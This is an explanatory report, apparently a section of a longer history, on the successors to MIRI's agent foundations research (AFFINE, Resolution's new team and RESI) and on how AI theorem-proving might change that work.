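After the team left MIRI, Demski continued to study when an agent can trust its successor. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he asked readers to support him with monthly donations. He also disagreed with Soares's case for private research. He thought secrecy had slowed the work considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback, and it had never been clear to him what would happen if MIRI did find something good.

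Supporters set up a small organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), to help former MIRI researchers, but it initially raised little money. In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar for thirty participants, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. It kept MIRI's emphasis on finding the right concepts and told participants not to aim for results within the month.

The clearest successor to MIRI's team is at Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team would work "in the spirit of" MIRI's. Three of its five members, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, had joined MIRI between 2015 and 2017. The team's subjects include concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and Gillen recommended "Embedded Agency" as the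 best explanation of why these subjects matter.

The team has kept most of the old programme but not the secrecy, since Resolution publishes by default after checking for possible misuse. The rest of the organisation instead studies how neural networks learn and how people can supervise them, and hopes to prove that some training methods are safe under stated assumptions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it has $160 million from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, almost eleven times what that funder gave MIRI in total. The grant supports all of Resolution's research, so it is not an endorsement of agent foundations alone.

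Other groups have similar aims but are not MIRI's successors. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, called its work agent foundations but pursued its own formal plan for alignment. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* uses the term for something broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, models its work on cryptography. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, formerly of OpenAI. Goldwasser won a Turing Award and co-invented a way to prove a claim without revealing anything else. RESI points out that people used to patch codes after each attack, until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met the definition under explicit assumptions. It wants to do the same for superintelligence.

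Like MIRI in 2014, RESI wants precise definitions before dangerous systems exist. It plans to study whether safety guarantees still hold when people combine AI models with tools and institutions, and to test promising designs in real systems. Unlike MIRI, it does not start from a theory of how an ideal agent should reason.

### What if AI can prove the theorems?

AI systems can now do some of the mathematics themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

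Resolution had argued in June that such abilities favour theoretical research on alignment, because proofs help to separate real progress from apparent progress if AI systems produce far more ideas than people can examine. But Resolution also said that choosing good definitions might be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems were still worse than the best human researchers at knowing what was worth proving. AFFINE similarly expected progress to depend increasingly on people who could find the right questions.

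Much of MIRI's difficulty lay there too. A program that proves theorems cannot solve the problem of logical counterfactuals until somebody states what a solution must satisfy, but it could help researchers discard bad definitions sooner. Eisenstat had done this by hand when he refuted Garrabrant's conjecture about counterfactuals, and an AI system might test dozens of conjectures in a day. RESI plans to use AI to test definitions as well as to write proofs.

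Gillen was less sure how much AI would help. Before joining Resolution, he had worried that automating alignment research might also speed up AI in general. He thought his team's work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that slowing the race towards it was generally more urgent. MIRI's leaders had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, but Gillen's team decided to continue the mathematics.
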